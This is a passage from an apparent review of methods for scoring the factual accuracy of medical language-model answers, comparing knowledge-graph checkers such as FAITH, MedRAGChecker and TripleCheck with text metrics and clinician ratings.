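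A more complete source can make one score more accurate and the other less so. If someone added the two missing true claims to the source, the closed-world score would rise to 0.80, which is the correct value. The score that excludes uncovered claims would rise to 8/9, or 0.89, which is further from the correct value than before, because the one remaining uncovered claim is false. The closed-world rule therefore works well when the source is nearly complete, but with a sparse source it mostly measures how much the source is missing.

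A score that drops claims the graph doesn't cover can be very misleading if it is reported without its coverage. A second answer might make ten claims, of which two are true and in the graph and eight are about drugs that the model invented. Dropping the eight uncovered claims gives a perfect 1.00, higher than the first answer's 0.86, although only a fifth of the second answer's claims are true. A developer who withheld answers with low scores would let this one through. With the coverage of 20% also reported, the developer could see that the true precision might be anywhere from 0.20 to 1.00.

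### Unmatched entities and missing relations

A graph can fail to cover a claim because it has no node for one of the entities, as with an invented drug, or because it has both nodes but no edge for the relation between them. For a newly discovered use of an old drug, the graph may have nodes for the drug and the disease but no treatment edge between them.

FAITH drops a claim if one of its entities is missing from the knowledge graph. If the entities are present but no edge links them directly, FAITH scores the claim by a longer path between them, so a true fact that is absent from the graph lowers the answer's score.

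Suppose an answer makes eight true claims, of which six have direct edges in the graph and score 1.00 each. If the entities in the other two are missing from the graph, FAITH leaves those claims out and the answer scores 1.00. If FAITH can match the entities but only paths of three relations connect them, the two claims score at most 0.33 each and the answer at most 0.83. FAITH therefore treats a missing entity as unknown (an open-world assumption) but a missing direct relation partly as evidence against the claim (closer to a closed-world assumption). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the graph can make the method underrate true claims.

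*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between matched entities and matched pairs in practice. It checked answers by four small medical language models to four sets of questions, using the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph (DRKG), which records relations among drugs, diseases, genes and side effects. The table gives the percentage of claims whose entities matched the graph, then the percentage for a stricter measure based on pairs of entities.

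| Questions | Med-Qwen2-7B | Med42-Llama3-8B | Meditron3-8B | PMC-LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (research) | 83.0 / 49.0 | 95.0 / 83.0 | 88.3 / 62.7 | 72.0 / 35.0 |
| MedQuAD (health websites) | 93.0 / 69.0 | 94.0 / 88.0 | 84.0 / 66.0 | 8.0 / 4.0 |
| LiveQA (questions from the public) | 84.2 / 51.3 | 68.5 / 56.4 | 70.0 / 52.6 | 65.0 / 30.0 |
| MedRedQA (questions from Reddit) | 90.0 / 53.4 | 92.0 / 74.3 | 90.2 / 46.3 | 92.7 / 86.6 |

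Coverage of pairs was always lower, often by 30 percentage points or more. It also depended heavily on the model. For the same research questions, the graph covered pairs in 83% of one model's claims and 35% of another's. A score that left out the uncovered claims would compare the two models on very different proportions of their answers.

The covered claims also tended to be better supported. For Med-Qwen2-7B's answers to LiveQA questions, the evidence supported 72.4% of all claims but 86.3% of covered ones. The rate was higher for covered claims in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and lower by at most 5 percentage points in the other 7.

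These figures are rough. One of the paper's appendix tables is still labelled "placeholder version", and the share of supported claims for Med42-Llama3-8B on LiveQA ranges from 12.3% to 82.5% across the tables, partly because different checkers produced the verdicts. People also checked 100 matched claims and found that the program had chosen the right subject in only 78% and the right object in only 76%. The program matched names by spelling alone, whereas FAITH uses the UMLS codes that link synonyms. UMLS is also much larger than DRKG, so FAITH's coverage could be quite different.

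### What happens when the graph changes

Zhou and colleagues repeated their main experiments with two other medical graphs, PrimeKG and OGBL-biokg, in place of UMLS. The five language models ranked in the same order, but FAITH's performance changed with the graph. A ranking may therefore hold across graphs even if the scores are not comparable. However, there were only five models, and they ranged from the small Llama 3 to GPT-4o, so the ranking might not hold for models closer in quality.

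They also deliberately damaged UMLS in three separate tests: deleting 20% of the edges at random, deleting 20% of the nodes along with their edges, and adding 20% more edges that were false. Performance fell when they deleted nodes or added false edges. They do not report a drop for deleted edges.

The graph's structure probably explains these results. The average UMLS concept has about 13 connections, so deleting one edge often leaves another short path. Deleting nodes does more damage because FAITH can check a claim only if both of its entities are in the graph. If each entity has an 80% chance of remaining, both remain for only 64% of claims, and FAITH drops the other 36%. False edges create short paths between unrelated concepts, which can make false claims look true.

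Real gaps in a knowledge graph may do more harm than random ones, because a graph is likely to lack many facts about the same rare disease or new drug, leaving no other path to replace them. A test that deleted every recent drug, for example, would better show how FAITH handles questions about new treatments.

### What a triple leaves out

A triple in the graph can also be too simple. The warfarin example has so far left out an exception. The US prescribing information reproduced in DrugCentral, an online drug database, advises pregnant women against the drug unless they have a mechanical heart valve, which puts them at risk of dangerous blood clots. Bryant Ranch Prepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2023), the label for one version of the drug, also lists preventing and treating clots after heart valve replacement among its uses.

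A simple graph might store these facts as two triples:

- (warfarin, contraindicated in, pregnancy)
- (warfarin, indicated for, clots after heart valve replacement)

For a pregnant woman with a mechanical valve, the triples conflict, and the graph does not record how to combine them. The exception means that her doctor has to weigh the risks of warfarin rather than apply the general ban automatically, and neither "indicated" nor "contraindicated" expresses this.

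A careful answer can lose points as a result. Suppose a model writes, "Pregnant women should not take warfarin, except some women with mechanical heart valves." This is more accurate than Answer A, which mentions no exception. If the program extracts only the general rule, both answers get the same score. If it extracts the exception as a separate claim, it may find no node for pregnant women with mechanical valves and drop the claim, so the scores are again the same. It may instead match the group to the node for pregnancy, and the careful answer may then lose points because the exception seems to contradict the graph.

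Other details cause similar problems:

- **Dose.** A drug can be safe at one dose and toxic at another, but a triple that links the drug to a disease has no place for a number.
- **Population.** Aspirin reduces fever, but doctors avoid it in children with viral infections because of Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness.
- **Time.** A treatment can be standard for years before a better one replaces it. A triple without dates cannot distinguish past advice from current advice.
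- **Strength of evidence.** "May cause" and "causes" are different claims, but a graph may record both with the same relation.

Some programs try to preserve these details when they extract claims. Ji and colleagues instruct GPT-4.1 to include negation, uncertainty and conditions in the relation, as in ("Drug A", "reduces X when", "taken with food"). This prevents the program from turning a conditional statement into an unconditional one. But the program must then match the relation to one of the graph's types, such as "treats" or "causes". If the graph has no relation for "reduces when taken with food", the program must ignore the condition or leave the claim unmatched.

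Defenders of knowledge graphs can reply that this is a fault of simple triples and not of graphs in general. Wikidata, for instance, allows editors to add *qualifiers* to a statement, such as the dates between which it was true. A medical graph could represent the warfarin rule as a node of its own:

- (rule 1, drug, warfarin)
- (rule 1, advice, contraindicated)
- (rule 1, applies to, pregnancy)
- (rule 1, exception, mechanical heart valve)

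This stores the exception correctly, but a score based on paths would need a new formula to use it. Warfarin and pregnancy are now two relations apart, so FAITH could give the correct general rule a score of at most 0.50. The path from warfarin to "mechanical heart valve" is the same length, although pregnancy triggers the rule and a mechanical heart valve suspends it. To distinguish the two, the program has to read all four triples together.

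Graphs can also record the strength of evidence to some extent. DOSSIER uses SemMedDB, a graph of relations that software extracted from medical paper abstracts. Zhang and colleagues kept only relations with at least 15 references, which left 7.3 million. This count is an imperfect measure because many papers can repeat the same weak finding, but it lets a program ignore relations that only one abstract mentions.

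To check claims about times and quantities, DOSSIER combines the graph with tables from the patient's record. For example, a claim might say that a patient had at least three diastolic blood pressure readings below 60 after first receiving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The graph identifies which drugs are vasopressors, and the tables contain the readings and times. A language model, which never sees the patient's data, writes a database query that combines the two, and the program counts the matching rows.

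Zhang and colleagues tested this on 4,250 claims generated from templates for 100 hospital admissions. With Claude 2 writing the queries, accuracy was 55.0% without the graph and 63.1% with it. Accuracy rose to 75.1% when the program also identified the medical concepts in each claim before writing the query. Claude 2 is outdated, but these results suggest a graph is much more useful when the program can reliably find the right nodes. The method suits claims about one patient's record and would need a different source of numbers to check general advice about doses.

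### TripleCheck: text and graph side by side

Checking each claim against both text and a graph is another way to handle missing or oversimplified facts. Text can express conditions that a triple leaves out, and a graph can contain well-known facts missing from the passages a search returns.

*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the drug company Novo Nordisk. It checks answers from systems that retrieve documents before writing. GPT-4.1 and a separate extraction program turn each answer into triples, and TripleCheck looks for the same triples in the retrieved documents. If it finds no exact match, a language model decides whether the documents support or contradict the claim.

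TripleCheck also searches the company's own graph, built by software from papers, clinical trials, patents and other sources. If the triple is missing there, the program retrieves documents that mention both entities and has a language model read them before reaching a verdict. It runs the same text check on claims with entities outside the graph's vocabulary.

The system keeps the two results separate, which gives the reader more information than a single score would. It labels each claim as supported by both sources, the graph only, the documents only, or neither, and adds a warning if either source contradicts it. Support from the graph alone suggests that the claim is true but that the answer's documents do not back it up. If only the documents support a claim, it may be a recent finding, or the graph may have a gap.

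González and colleagues tested TripleCheck on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, based on research abstracts. TripleCheck reached an F1 of 0.70, while four text-only models scored between 0.40 and 0.79 on the same claims, so it was competitive but not the best. The result is also little evidence that the graph helped, because TripleCheck could label a claim as supported only if the documents supported it. The researchers did not test the system without the graph, which would have shown the graph's contribution more directly.

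The best evidence for that contribution comes from claims that SciFact labels as unsupported or contradicted. TripleCheck found support in the graph alone for about 10% of them. One such claim, that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of the amino acid homocysteine, is well established, but the supplied abstract did not support it. A program that used only the abstract would treat the claim as unsupported, while TripleCheck can show that the problem is a missing source.

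A biomedical researcher who reviewed 30 examples found this distinction useful. When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher took this as a sign that retrieval was incomplete, not that the claim was doubtful. This is one person's opinion, and it may place too much trust in the graph. Software extracted the graph's relations from documents, so an edge can reflect a misreading or a weak study. TripleCheck shows the underlying documents, so readers can check for these problems.

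### MedRAGChecker: one combined score

The system that Ji and colleagues built combines the evidence into a single number. A language model estimates the probability *p* that the retrieved passages support a claim. The program also looks for matching triples in DRKG and calculates a graph score *g*, which depends on how closely the claim's wording matches a triple and how plausible TransE finds that triple. The combined support is:

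*P* = σ(β × logit(*p*) + (1 − β) × logit(*g*))

Here logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1, and β is the weight of the text. Suppose the passages seem to support a claim strongly, with *p* = 0.93, but the graph score is 0.20. With equal weights, the average of the two logits is 0.60, so the combined support is 0.65. If the program cannot match a claim to the graph, it uses the text alone, so missing entities neither lower the score nor remove the claim.

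To calculate TransE's part of the graph score, the program converts TransE's distance *d* into a plausibility of σ(−*d*). Because a distance is never negative, the plausibility never exceeds 0.5, even for a perfect triple. Ji and colleagues found that the graph scores fell within a narrow range, which made many decisions depend heavily on β. Stretching the scores to cover the range from 0 to 1 made the decisions much more stable.

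The paper illustrates the benefit by checking the claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved passage states that aspirin reduces fever but also includes a warning about Reye's syndrome. The text checker did not account for the warning and gave the claim a support score of 0.93. The graph connects aspirin with Reye's syndrome, and Reye's syndrome with children and viral infections. After the program added this evidence, the score fell to 0.20.

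A graph should catch this kind of error, but the example does not follow the published method. It gives the graph's support as −0.70, although the formula needs a value between 0 and 1. It also relies on several connected triples, while the method scores triples one at a time. The paper lists statements that need several steps among the method's weaknesses.

The overall results are mixed. The table shows how the verdicts on covered claims changed when GPT-4.1 checked the text and the program then added the graph. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four question sets.

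| Answers by | Supported | Contradicted | Safety errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 70.1 → 75.6 | 21.8 → 18.6 | 29.9 → 24.4 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 70.2 → 77.0 | 18.1 → 23.0 | 29.8 → 17.5 |
| Meditron3-8B | 58.2 → 66.8 | 20.6 → 33.2 | 41.8 → 23.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 23.2 → 22.2 | 38.8 → 77.8 | 76.8 → 67.3 |

The safety error rate fell for every model because the program's verdicts on the same claims changed, not because the answers became safer. The rates also may not measure the same thing throughout. The paper defines a safety error as a contradicted claim about a risky subject, such as a drug's side effects. But in the text-only results, the safety error rate and the share of supported claims add up to exactly 100% for all four models, so the rate seems to include claims that merely lacked evidence.

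Ji and colleagues tested whether the new verdicts were better by having people judge safety-related claims for which the graph had changed the decision. The text-only verdicts agreed with the human labels for 63.4% of these claims, and the combined verdicts for 69.8%. Ji and colleagues also report that the graph corrected 31% of the changed decisions. If that figure refers to the same claims, the graph must also have changed about 25% of the decisions from right to wrong, since the net gain was only 6.4 percentage points.

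The annotators had to judge each claim from the retrieved passages alone, so their labels show whether the graph helped the program read those passages correctly. If the graph supplied a true fact that the passages lacked, as in TripleCheck's vitamin B12 example, accepting a claim based on that fact would count as a mistake.

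## Which scores agree with expert judgement

When Zhou and colleagues asked 20 clinicians to rate medical answers, scores from FAITH, which checks answers against a knowledge graph, correlated with the ratings at 0.696, higher than any other score in the study. BLEU-4 correlated at only 0.081. These results make it plausible that FAITH is the better measure of factuality, since a good factuality score should give high marks to the answers that experts rate highly. However, experts' ratings reflect more than whether an answer is true, and a score's agreement with them can change greatly from one set of texts to another.

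### What a correlation with experts measures

Most studies measure agreement as a correlation across many texts, which can be high even if the score is badly wrong about one of them. Suppose experts rate ten answers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 out of 5. An automatic score matches the experts on nine answers but rates one of the two worst 4. The correlation is still 0.78, although a developer who relied on the score would accept a possibly dangerous answer.

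Correlation also does not depend on scale. A score that was always exactly a tenth of the experts' rating would have a correlation of 1 with it. Correlation is therefore a good test of whether a score can rank answers, but it does not show how low a score must be to justify withholding an answer.

Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any score can correlate with their judgements. In the study of clinical notes by Ben Abacha and colleagues, the annotators' results correlated with each other at 0.67 on average. If their errors are independent, even a perfect measure would correlate with one annotator's results at only about √0.67, or 0.82. A correlation of 0.7 would then be closer to the maximum than it appears.

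### Accuracy and completeness in clinical notes

Ben Abacha and colleagues measured accuracy and completeness separately. Annotators with a medical background listed the facts in each generated note and in its reference. They marked each generated fact as correct, incorrect (such as a dose copied wrongly from the conversation) or hallucinated, meaning it had no basis in the source. They also counted the medical facts that the generated note left out. The researchers used these counts to calculate factual precision and recall, a hallucination rate (hallucinated facts as a share of all facts in the generated note) and an omission rate (omitted facts as a share of all facts in the reference).

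The annotators did this for 400 short summaries of doctor-patient conversations (MTS-DIALOG), 182 summaries of radiology reports (MEDIQA-RRS) and 54 long consultation notes (CONSULT-FACTS). The table shows Pearson correlations for four of the 21 scores in the study. A useful score should correlate positively with precision and recall and negatively with hallucinations and omissions. MedBARTScore uses a language model to calculate how probable one text is given another, and gives medical words twice the usual weight.

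| Texts | Score | Precision | Recall | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS-DIALOG | ROUGE-L F1 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| | BERTScore F1 | 0.09 | 0.44 | −0.08 | −0.56 |
| | MIST | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.08 | −0.51 |
| | MedBARTScore | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.27 |
| MEDIQA-RRS | ROUGE-L F1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.29 | −0.69 |
| | BERTScore F1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| | MIST | 0.11 | 0.73 | −0.10 | −0.52 |
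| | MedBARTScore | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| CONSULT-FACTS | ROUGE-L F1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.56 | −0.79 |
| | BERTScore F1 | 0.66 | 0.69 | −0.49 | −0.79 |
| | MIST | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.44 |
| | MedBARTScore | 0.61 | 0.35 | −0.67 | −0.42 |

Scores based on a reference were generally better at measuring completeness than accuracy. The best correlation of any score with recall was 0.64 on MTS-DIALOG, 0.73 on MEDIQA-RRS and 0.80 on CONSULT-FACTS, compared with 0.46, 0.40 and 0.70 for precision. The difference was largest for the recall version of BERTScore on MTS-DIALOG. It correlated at −0.71 with omissions but at only 0.07 with precision, so it detected missing facts well but was almost useless for judging whether the rest of the summary was true. The generated summaries in that dataset averaged 15 words and the references 36, so missing facts probably accounted for much of the difference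 in quality between summaries.

On the long consultation notes, however, ROUGE-L correlated with factual precision at 0.70, about the same as FAITH's correlation with clinicians, although ROUGE-L only counts shared words and uses no medical knowledge. One likely reason is that the references for these notes were drafted by summarisation programs and then corrected by people, which Ben Abacha and colleagues point out makes shared wording more likely. When a correct note and its reference use the same phrases, a difference in wording is a better sign of an error than usual. The set is also small, with 54 notes, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.53 to 0.81.

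The other four sets contain over 9,200 pairs of note sections from the same consultation collection. Here the annotators highlighted wrong and missing phrases instead of listing facts, so there are no figures for precision or recall. The correlations were much weaker:

| Section | Strongest with hallucinations | Strongest with omissions |
|---|---|---|
| History of the present illness | −0.30 | −0.23 |
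| Assessment | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Examination | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Test results | −0.25 | −0.24 |

On CONSULT-FACTS, the strongest correlations were −0.73 with hallucinations and −0.85 with omissions. Some of the drop may come from how the annotators counted errors. A phrase-based count divides the number of errors by the number of words, and it can count a repeated error each time it appears. A score's agreement with experts therefore depends partly on how the experts record their judgements.

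Even these figures may be slightly too high. Ben Abacha and colleagues tested more than 50 scores and variants, and chose the 21 partly because they correlated well with human judgements on MTS-DIALOG and the consultation notes. Some of the 21 may have done well on those texts by chance.

### Similar summaries and better summaries

Zhou and colleagues say BLEU-4's low correlation with clinicians' judgements is consistent with an earlier study, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023). That study found correlations of only about 0.2 between automatic scores and doctors' judgements, but it measured something other than accuracy.

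Van Veen and colleagues had ten physicians compare summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by medical experts, without knowing which was which. The physicians judged which summary was more complete, which contained less false information and which was more concise, on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers measured how similar the two summaries were with BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and MEDCON, then correlated this similarity with the strength of the preference, regardless of which summary the physician preferred. They expected preferences to be weaker when the summaries were more alike.

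BERTScore and MEDCON correlated most strongly with physicians' preferences on correctness, and BLEU with their preferences on completeness, but all of these correlations were weak. A low correlation in this test does not show that a score fails to detect errors. Two accurate summaries can have low similarity because they use different words or emphasise different findings, while a physician may have no preference between them on correctness. The test also treats a strong preference for GPT-4's summary the same as a strong preference for the expert's, although only the latter suggests that GPT-4 made the mistake.

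The study's results on the human summaries are better evidence against similarity scores. Over the three questions, the physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of cases and the expert's in 19%, and rated the two equally in the rest. The experts' summaries contained invented information in 12% of cases, compared with 5% for GPT-4's. In one case, the medical expert added a urinary tract infection that the patient's notes did not support, and a reader blamed the model for it. A similarity score that uses such a summary as its reference will be higher when a model repeats the invented infection than when it leaves it out.

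### Checking claims instead of words

Comparing claims can improve a score's agreement with experts even when the score needs a reference. *DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits each reference note into claims and uses a language model to check whether the generated note supports each one. The share of supported claims, called claim recall, measures completeness.

They compared claim recall with the recall versions of ROUGE-L and MEDCON on clinical notes from ACI-BENCH. To save annotation time, they selected only pairs of notes that the two scores ranked in opposite orders. Three medical experts then estimated what share of the reference claims each note contained. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with the experts, first for the score in the left column and then for claim recall with GPT-4 as the judge. Mistral is a language model with public weights, and TRUE is a model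 trained specifically to decide whether one text follows from another.

| Score compared with GPT-4's claim recall | Examination | Assessment and plan |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.33 / 0.79 | −0.39 / 0.73 |
| MEDCON recall | 0.14 / 0.75 | 0.13 / 0.82 |
| Claim recall judged by Mistral | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.70 |
| Claim recall judged by TRUE | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.25 / 0.52 |

Claim recall with GPT-4 as the judge agreed most closely with the experts in every comparison. The choice of judge mattered as well as the method. In one example, the reference stated that the patient's abdomen had no masses or tenderness, but the generated note mentioned only the lack of tenderness. Unlike GPT-4 and the experts, Mistral counted the full claim as supported, on the grounds that a lack of tenderness could indicate that there were no masses.

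However, the selection of pairs exaggerates the gap. The table leaves out the pairs that ROUGE-L and GPT-4's claim recall ranked in the same order, which were most of them. In the remaining pairs, if the experts agreed with one score, the other had to be wrong. The experts also saw the list of reference claims and estimated the same quantity that claim recall calculates, which gave claim recall a further advantage over scores that count words or concepts.

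The experts in Xie and colleagues' study judged only completeness. A note could contain every reference claim and add a false diagnosis without lowering its claim recall. Xie and colleagues also define claim precision, the share of the generated note's claims that the reference supports, but they did not test it against expert judgement. Their results give good reason to compare claims instead of words, but they are weak evidence about which score best detects false statements.

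### Does medical knowledge help?

UMLS seems to help a little with recognising different names for the same diagnosis. *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten automatic scores with human ratings of diagnoses that ChatGPT suggested for 186 hospital progress notes. A version of BERTScore that uses embeddings from SapBERT, a model trained on UMLS, had the highest Spearman correlation with the ratings, at 0.185, compared with 0.113 for ROUGE-L.

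This is weak support for knowledge graphs. The SapBERT score did not do significantly better than ROUGE-L, and its correlation of 0.185 is low. The score also uses UMLS only to recognise similar terms, whereas FAITH uses it as evidence for a claim. Another score in the study, which counts shared UMLS concept codes much as MEDCON does, had a correlation of only 0.060, so using UMLS did not guarantee a better result than counting shared words.

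Croxford and colleagues also report no significant difference between the SapBERT scores and the human ratings, using a test of whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than the other. Scores that rank the diagnoses almost at random could give the same result, so it adds little evidence of agreement.

The human ratings combined whether a diagnosis was plausible, how specific it was and whether the list left out important diagnoses, so they did not measure accuracy alone. A correct diagnosis of "sepsis" could score lower than "sepsis from influenza pneumonia". The SapBERT score correlated slightly better with the ratings for plausibility alone (0.220).

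Some scores that had done well elsewhere failed on this task. ClinicalBLEURT, which Ben Abacha and colleagues trained on clinical notes, had the strongest correlation with hallucinations in three of their four sets of note sections. In the diagnosis study its correlation was −0.176, so it tended to give better diagnoses lower scores. COMET, originally developed for translation, had a Kendall rank correlation of −0.024. Croxford and colleagues note that it had the best agreement with experts, 0.37, on MedAlign, a collection of doctors' instructions about health records. A high correlation on one medical task therefore doesn't show that a score will work on another.

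### FAITH and the 20 clinicians

The clinician study by Zhou and colleagues is more relevant to factuality because the raters assessed it directly. The raters were 20 clinicians working in the UK, each with at least five years of experience. They assessed answers from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and the official source to 16 questions from MS-AKT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Each clinician rated five answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance and potential harm, and gave an overall rating.

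At least two clinicians rated each answer. Their agreement was good for this kind of judgement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, the clinicians rated the official answers highest, followed by GPT-4o's and then Llama 3.1's.

The correlation of 0.696 is based on at most 48 answers, three for each of 16 questions. This is consistent with the number of ratings, since 20 clinicians rating five answers each produce 100 ratings, or about two per answer. The main text gives no confidence interval for the correlation, but the standard approximation for 48 independent answers gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.82. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because three answers to the same question are not fully independent.

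FAITH's advantage over BLEU-4 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The same approximation gives BLEU-4 an interval of about −0.21 to 0.36, well below FAITH's. But the study is too small to reliably distinguish FAITH from a fairly good score. A score with a correlation of 0.50 would have an interval of 0.25 to 0.69, which overlaps FAITH's considerably. The main text states BLEU-4's correlation and shows those of FActScore, MEDCON, imapScore and the other scores in a chart. All are lower than FAITH's, but in a sample this small, a lower correlation does not establish that a score is worse.

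It is also unclear from the text which of the clinicians' ratings the 0.696 correlation refers to. This matters because an irrelevant answer can be entirely true, and a small factual error can be very harmful. If the figure is for the overall rating, it is less direct evidence about factuality than a correlation with the factuality rating alone.

### Differences between answers and between their sources

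Some of FAITH's correlation may come from differences between the three sources of the answers. A score could give all official answers a high mark, all GPT-4o answers a medium one and all Llama 3.1 answers a low one. It would correlate with the clinicians' ratings because it ranks the three sources correctly, even though it would not distinguish good GPT-4o answers from bad ones.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of the variation in both the scores and the ratings that comes from differences between the sources' averages. Suppose also that these averages line up perfectly. If *r*_w is the correlation among answers from the same source, the overall correlation is:

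*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*_w

The table gives the value of *r*_w that would produce FAITH's result.

| Share of variation between sources | Correlation if *r*_w is zero | *r*_w needed for 0.696 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 70% | 0.70 | About 0 |

Differences between sources would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Moderate differences are more plausible, and FAITH would then still have some ability to rank answers from the same source. Separate correlations for each source would settle the question, but the main text does not report them. A hospital that wants to flag the worst answers from a single model needs a high correlation within that model's answers, and the overall correlation could overstate how well FAITH would flag them.

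The mixture of sources can't explain FAITH's lead by itself, since every score could have benefited from it. But the official answers create a problem for scores that need a reference, because the reference is usually the official answer itself. Zhou and colleagues do not say in the main text what reference they used when scoring those answers.

If the study compared each official answer with itself, BLEU-4 gave a perfect score to a third of the answers, the same third that the clinicians rated highest on average. This should have raised BLEU-4's correlation with the clinicians' ratings, but the correlation was only 0.081. The study may have used a different reference or left the official answers out when testing BLEU-4, or the clinicians' preference for these answers may have been small compared with the variation among individual answers. If the official answers were left out for BLEU-4,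 FAITH would have been tested on answers with a wider range of quality, which usually makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

### What the competing scores had to work with

The comparison with FActScore matters most for choosing between text and a graph, but it depends on which text FActScore searched. The original version uses Wikipedia, which covers many diseases but often lacks the detail of a clinical guideline. Zhou and colleagues do not say in the main text which knowledge source or language model they used for FActScore. FAITH used UMLS, a large medical source. If FActScore had only Wikipedia, its lower correlation could mean that UMLS is a better source for medical answers, rather than that triples are better evidence than text.

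FActScore's method of splitting answers into claims also works badly on medical answers. Huang and colleagues found that it turned conditions into separate false claims. FAITH extracts claims with a prompt that includes examples written by clinicians. A fairer test would give FActScore's checking method the same claims as FAITH and a set of clinical guidelines to search. Any remaining difference would then come from how the two scores use their evidence.

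Zhou and colleagues also used an unusual version of BERTScore, with voyage-3-large, a newer general-purpose embedding model, in place of BERT. They probably did this to make BERTScore a stronger baseline, but the result may not apply to the standard version that most medical studies report.

These gaps make it harder to tell whether FAITH's lead comes from the graph, the medical source, better claim extraction or some combination of these. They do not suggest that its correlation is wrong.

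### Trial summaries and single claims

FAITH also agreed with experts on a different task. The FactPICO dataset contains 345 summaries of 115 randomised controlled trials. The models Alpaca, Llama-2 and GPT-4 wrote the summaries, and experts assessed their factuality. FAITH's correlation with the expert assessments was 0.61, again the highest in the comparison. If each summary counts as one data point, the 95% interval is about 0.54 to 0.67, much narrower than in the clinician study.

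The experts ranked Alpaca above GPT-4, although GPT-4 was by far the more capable model, and FAITH's average scores closely matched the experts' ranking. This is evidence that FAITH's scores do not simply reflect how capable a model is in general. But the summaries again came from three sources, so differences between the models may account for part of the correlation.

It is also unclear why FAITH does so well on this task. A summary has to report what one trial found, and a general graph such as UMLS is unlikely to contain the results of individual trials. If a trial found no benefit from an established drug but the summary says the drug worked, UMLS may well support the false summary, because it records the drug as a treatment for the disease. FAITH's correlation of 0.61 suggests either that such errors were uncommon in FactPICO or that the score also responds to other features of a summary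 that experts dislike. It would be useful to know how FAITH scores a summary that contradicts its trial but agrees with general medical knowledge.

Tests on single claims avoid the effects of averaging over a whole answer. Zhou and colleagues used two existing collections with known answers, HealthFC with 750 medical claims and BEAR-FACT with 300. In both, FAITH generally scored true claims higher than false ones. They present this mainly as a difference between the two score distributions, and do not report in the main text how many claims FAITH would classify correctly.

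The scores of true and false claims can differ clearly on average and still overlap a great deal. If the average true claim scored one standard deviation above the average false one, and both sets of scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen true claim would score higher than a false one only 76% of the time. With 750 claims, that difference would be highly statistically significant, but a program that used the scores to flag individual claims would make many mistakes. A human audit of the verdicts on individual claims, like the one done for VeriScore, would be more informative than a significance test.

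No other team seems to have repeated the clinician study or the FactPICO comparison. The nearest independent work, a system by Ji and colleagues, combines evidence from text with a biomedical knowledge graph. It uses a different graph and formula, so its results cannot confirm FAITH's.

### Comparison with language models as judges

The clinician study also did not include the simplest alternative, which is to ask a strong language model to grade the whole answer. Zhou and colleagues discuss this approach but object that the grading model can invent facts itself. FActScore and imapScore also use language models, but only for particular steps.

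Other studies suggest that a language model grading answers directly could rival FAITH. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated language models' grades with experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, almost exactly FAITH's figure in the clinician study. The lowest correlations tended to come from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts graded on several qualities, and the highest came from tasks that included grading clinical skills and summaries.

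This is only a rough guide, because the studies used different texts and asked experts about different qualities, often ones other than factuality. *Beyond the Individual* (2026), for instance, compared a judge with licensed physicians on 150 clinical intake notes by three models. The correlations ranged from 0.664 to 0.862, depending on the set of criteria used. As in FAITH's study, differences between the models may have contributed to these figures.

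Some researchers still prefer human judges for factual accuracy. In *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers in two languages, GPT-5.4-mini graded several qualities, including completeness and whether an answer gave usable guidance. Its grades on those two exactly matched the human grades for at least 73% of the answers in a validation sample. For factual accuracy, two medically trained annotators judged the answers independently and then resolved their disagreements.

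## Stability, separation of models, explanation and reliance on language models

Besides agreement with clinicians, Zhou and colleagues give four reasons for checking medical answers against a graph. They argue that FAITH can separate better models from worse ones, that rewording an answer barely changes its score, that the score shows which claim is wrong, and that no language model decides the verdict. The experiments support each argument to some extent, but most of the results have another possible explanation.

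### Telling models apart

Five models answered questions from four medical collections: MedQA, MMLU, MS-AKT and LiveQA. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM, which had extra training on medical texts. FAITH scores consistently distinguished all five (p < 0.004). On average, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and TransE scores were about the same for all of them. BLEU-4, MEDCON and FActScore separated some models but not others. For example, the FActScore results for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini did not differ significantly on MedQA.

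Separating models is a reasonable minimum requirement, because a score that gives every model the same mark is useless for comparing them. But a score can meet it without measuring truth. For example, a program that only counted words would separate any models whose answers differ in average length. As with the scores for single claims, a low p-value doesn't show that the difference between models is large.

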